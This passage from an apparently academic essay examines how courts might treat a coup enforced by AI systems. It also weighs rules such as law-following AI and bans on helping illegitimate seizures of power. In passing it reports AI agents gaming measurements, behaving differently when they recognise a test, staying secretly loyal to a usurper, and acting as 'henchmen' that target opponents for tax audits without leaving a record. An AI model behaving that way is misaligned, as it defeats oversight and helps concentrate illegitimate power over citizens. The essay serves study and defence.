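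The officials might be the AI systems. Kolt considers whether developers could build agents that take what Hart called the internal point of view, which means using rules as standards for judging conduct rather than merely behaving in line with them. Kolt treats this as an open question and says the difference would be hard to measure, because AI agents tend to find shortcuts that satisfy a measurement without achieving its aim. The answer hardly matters in the teacher's case, because the president's systems obey him, not a rule about how law is made. If they did accept his constitution as a standard, they could refuse him when he broke it, and he would again depend on officials who might say no.

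Or the regime may have no officials. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that autonomous AI has a power that is neither legal nor illegal, since AI agents are not legal persons and sanctions do not motivate them. A regime that ran entirely on such power would have obedience without law. But Veitch describes systems that their makers no longer control, whereas here a man gave the orders, and a court could judge him under the ordinary law of treason.

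This leaves the judges, the only human officials in the example outside the president's circle. Munir's judgment in 1958 was one act of cooperation among many thousands. On Hart's account, the judges' acceptance in the teacher's case might be most of what turns the president's control into a legal system. They could not plausibly say they were only reporting a practice that other officials had already settled.

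The president could appoint AI judges instead. They would issue rulings for him, but whether they could accept his rule depends on the question Kolt leaves open. Even human judges might not be fully independent of him, since some American judges already use AI to research and draft their opinions. Kolt expects a few underlying models to power most legal AI agents, so one model's bias could affect the decree, the arrest and the judgment.

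### Grenada and Fiji: what the judges could know

Here is how Haynes's four conditions from Grenada and the factors that the Supreme Court of Fiji weighed in 2025 apply to the teacher's case after six months.

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grenada: firmly established, with no rival | Met | Nobody else controls anything, though Fiji's judges in 2001 would have counted an elected government ready to return. |
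| Grenada: people by and large obey | Met | Machines detect or prevent most breaches. |
| Grenada: they obey from acceptance, not fear | Undecidable | Nobody can safely refuse. |
| Grenada: not oppressive and undemocratic | Failed | The president cancelled an election and jails strikers. |
| Fiji: government operates effectively | Met | Taxes, pensions and prisons run as before. |
| Fiji: people obey the new laws | Met | Almost everyone complies. |
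| Fiji: length of time | Failed | Fiji's 2001 government lost after about seven months. |
| Fiji: popular elections | Failed | There have been none. |
| Fiji: people have relied on the new order | Met | They have signed contracts and paid taxes under it. |
| Fiji: refusal would risk disorder | Undecidable | Machines would keep services running whatever the court decided, unless the president switched them off. |
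| Fiji: consistent with its democratic preamble | Failed | The text makes him president for life. |
| Fiji: protects basic rights | Failed | The strike decree shows the opposite. |
| Fiji: the people can amend it | Failed | Only the president can. |
| Fiji: broad acceptance or acquiescence | Undecidable | Obedience is no evidence of either. |

The outcome depends largely on who has to prove acceptance. If the government has to prove it, as in Fiji in 2001, the government loses because it has made the proof impossible to obtain. The teacher loses if judges infer consent from the fact that the country is quiet, as they did in Seychelles.

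AI systems could make long rule and election wins weaker evidence that people accept a ruler. Treating a long period in control as evidence of acceptance makes some sense when the ruler has needed human helpers throughout. But Forethought thinks AI systems might keep a ruler in power indefinitely, and ten years in power by that means would show little about consent. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state with sole access to the best AI systems wins landslides with perfectly judged messages while monitoring the population and selectively prosecuting opponents. A court that relied on elections would therefore need to ask whether the opposition had access to comparable systems, as well as whether people could vote freely.

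Good services would not prove acceptance either. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that an AI system can perform well without earning legitimacy in the sociological sense, meaning that the people subject to power believe it is exercised rightfully. Abiri thinks people need to see who made the rules, understand the reasons for them and have a real way to contest decisions. A judge could look for these things, but the teacher's government offers none of them.

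A president might avoid the acceptance test by pleading necessity. In Forethought's scenario, the same head of state attacks his own country's critical infrastructure, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. A judge would have to find out who caused the emergency, and much of the evidence would be in systems the president controlled.

### Whether courts would ratify it

Going by past rulings, courts would recognize an order enforced by AI systems. Fear explains many of those rulings, and a president who can monitor every judge and arrest one without any police officer's cooperation is more frightening than most juntas. Judges might also help him well before the coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, they give in to pressure and let a popular president replace civil servants with AI systems that put his directives first. This could look like an ordinary dispute about how to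 run the civil service.

Enforcement by AI systems could make a favourable ruling easier to extract but less useful to the ruler. Past usurpers wanted rulings partly to reassure civil servants and soldiers. A president who has replaced both with AI systems has less use for a judgment and could close the court. The judges would also lose bargaining power, since the kind of concession Dias had in mind in Rhodesia depends on a ruler who wants their approval.

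Which effect is stronger probably depends on timing. Forethought expects automation to be gradual, so during the seizure the president would still rely on some engineers, officers and power station operators, and a ruling would help him get their cooperation. Foreign lenders and governments would care about the ruling for longer. Judges would have the most influence in the first weeks, when the evidence of control is also weakest. The efficacy doctrine encourages them to wait and see whether the regime lasts, but by then their ruling may no longer matter to anyone.

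A ruling could also matter for a new reason, if the president's AI systems were built to obey the law.

### Systems that refuse illegal orders

Ghiotto (2025) argues that the American military should be the final check on a president who orders a coup, because soldiers have a duty to disobey unlawful orders even if the president is immune from prosecution for giving them. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose a similar duty for AI agents. Such an agent would be loyal to the person it works for, but only within the law. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, it would refuse illegal orders and illegal ways of carrying out lawful ones.

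O'Keefe and colleagues call agents without such limits "AI henchmen" and worry most about them in government, where immunity often protects officials and the state from lawsuits. An article in Lawfare gives the example of AI tax agents that pick the government's opponents for audits and leave no record of a decision that a court could examine.

Earlier writers mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI systems can now read statutes and cases themselves, and that the law should place duties directly on AI agents. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, identifies these direct duties as the proposal's central innovation, since an agent would have legal duties without the full rights of a legal person.

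Developers also publish rules for their own models. Kolt points out that Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, does not absolutely prohibit breaking the law. It does absolutely prohibit helping anyone seize illegitimate and extreme control over a society, which addresses coups more directly than a general duty to obey the law would. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that all such documents could in principle be required to begin with a common section that overrides the rest.

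Either kind of rule would help most at the start. When the president orders the robots to close parliament, only one constitution is in force and the order plainly violates it. If the robots refuse, he needs soldiers again. The problem is harder later, if he has taken power by other means, such as AI systems secretly loyal to him, and tells the tax office's law-following agents that there is a new constitution.

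### Which constitution a law-following system should follow

The agents then need a way to decide which constitution is law. O'Keefe's *Law-Following AI 1* (2022) defined law-following as compliance with "some defined set of human-originating rules", which leaves the choice of rules open. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) argues that systems should follow rules made by legitimate institutions. It treats the choice between different countries' laws as a design decision, and suggests that a system could make that choice using location data and a regularly updated legal database. But location can't settle which of two rival constitutions applies in the same territory, and whoever updates the database can replace one with the other overnight.

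Judges faced the same gap in Fiji in 2025, when some lawyers suggested that the judges' oath to uphold the constitution prevented them from doubting the 2013 text. The judges answered that they had sworn to uphold it in accordance with Fiji's law as a whole, so the common law still required them to decide whether the text was in force. An AI system instructed to obey "the constitution" would need an equivalent of that common law.

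Efficacy would be the simplest test to give an AI system, but it would defeat the purpose, because the system would protect the old constitution only until the usurper won and then start enforcing his decrees. This would be worse than the same behaviour in human officials, who change sides at different times and so give a lawful government a chance to recover. Thousands of copies of one model, applying the same test to the same evidence, could switch together, and their switching would itself make the new order effective. The evidence might also be false, and Forethought warns that AI systems have less context than people and are easier to deceive about recent events. If a usurper convinced the systems for even an hour that he had won, they would start enforcing his decrees, and that would make his victory real.

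Developers could instead train the system to follow the courts. Forethought objects that complete deference would let the judges themselves stage a coup, whereas today's soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that awarded itself executive power. Deference would also mean that a usurper had to capture only the court. If Pakistan's administration in 2000 had run on systems that obeyed its highest court, the ruling that Musharraf got from a purged bench would have given him control of every system at once. Forethought suggests that a system could predict what the judges would say if they were of sound mind and acting in good faith. This would help with a purged court, but the system would then be deciding which judges were acting in good faith.

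Another possibility is permanent loyalty to the constitution that was in force when the system went into service, unless someone changes it by its own amendment procedure. Such a system would never join the usurper, but the rule has serious costs:

- It does not stop a ruler who takes power through amendments, as in El Salvador.
- It never accepts a new beginning. In Fiji, a system loyal to the 1997 constitution would still be refusing to apply every statute that elected parliaments have passed since 2014.
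- It protects bad constitutions as firmly as good ones. With perfect enforcement, an unjust regime that installed such systems could survive any revolution, including one that nearly everyone supported.

A ban on helping with illegitimate seizures of power, like Anthropic's, avoids some of this, because a usurper cannot satisfy it by issuing a new constitution. But people disagree about which seizures are illegitimate, as they did in Grenada in 1979, and the ban gives less guidance about a ruler who took power years ago.

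A better rule might borrow from Lord Pearce's dissent in the Rhodesian case and let the system carry out a usurper's routine measures, but not those that impair citizens' rights or directly help him. The president's agents could keep paying pensions and registering births but refuse to enforce the strike decree until he had held an election that he could have lost. They would have to judge which measures helped him, and they could easily get this wrong, as Lord Pearce did when he thought Madzimbamuto's detention passed the test.

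Weapons need a stricter rule. Forethought tentatively suggests banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to respond to any domestic uprising. The rule would apply whichever constitution was in force, and it would restore soldiers' power to refuse to fire. But a lawful government would have to fight a real armed rebellion without some of its best weapons. That drawback seems acceptable, since a government that cannot find soldiers willing to defend it has other serious problems.

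### Who controls the rules

All of these rules depend on who controls the systems. A ruler with enough access could retrain them, and Forethought accepts that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards on the way to taking power. It expects contracts with AI companies and outside oversight to be harder for one person to remove. Kolt notes that AI agents often recognise a test and behave differently during it, so testing may not reveal whether a system will refuse. Kolt also notes that making AI follow the law becomes circular when AI increasingly helps to write it. The president's systems could draft decrees that made each of his orders lawful, and agents that checked only for legality under the latest decree would then obey.

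Abiri raises a different objection to leaving the matter to developers. Even if a company adopts fair procedures for its rulebook, the people it governs have not authorised it to make rules for them. If an American company's rulebook determines which of two constitutions another country's tax office applies, the company has decided a question that belongs to that country's courts and people. A statute would have more authority, but the usurper would claim the power to repeal it, and the system would again have to determine whether he had that power.

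Forethought most firmly advises searching in advance for as many ambiguous cases as possible, including absurd and controversial ones, and testing both the rules and the models on them. A developer could start with the reported coup cases, asking what a model running Fiji's tax office would have done in June 2000, in April 2009 and after the 2014 election, and whether anyone would have wanted it to do the same thing each time.
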